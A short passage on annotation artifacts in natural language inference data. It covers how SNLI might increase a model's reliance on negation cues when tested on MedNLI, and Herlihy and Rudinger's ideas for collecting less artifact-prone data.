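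Researchers could test whether adding SNLI makes a model rely more on negation by training models with and without SNLI, then comparing them on MedNLI pairs whose hypothesis contains a negation but does not contradict the premise.

Outside data collected differently from the target corpus should be less likely to repeat its artifacts. Herlihy and Rudinger suggest giving annotators varied or random prompts, or having them choose from a fixed set of useful inferences instead of writing their own. But they doubt that varied prompts would avoid the old patterns without introducing new artifacts.
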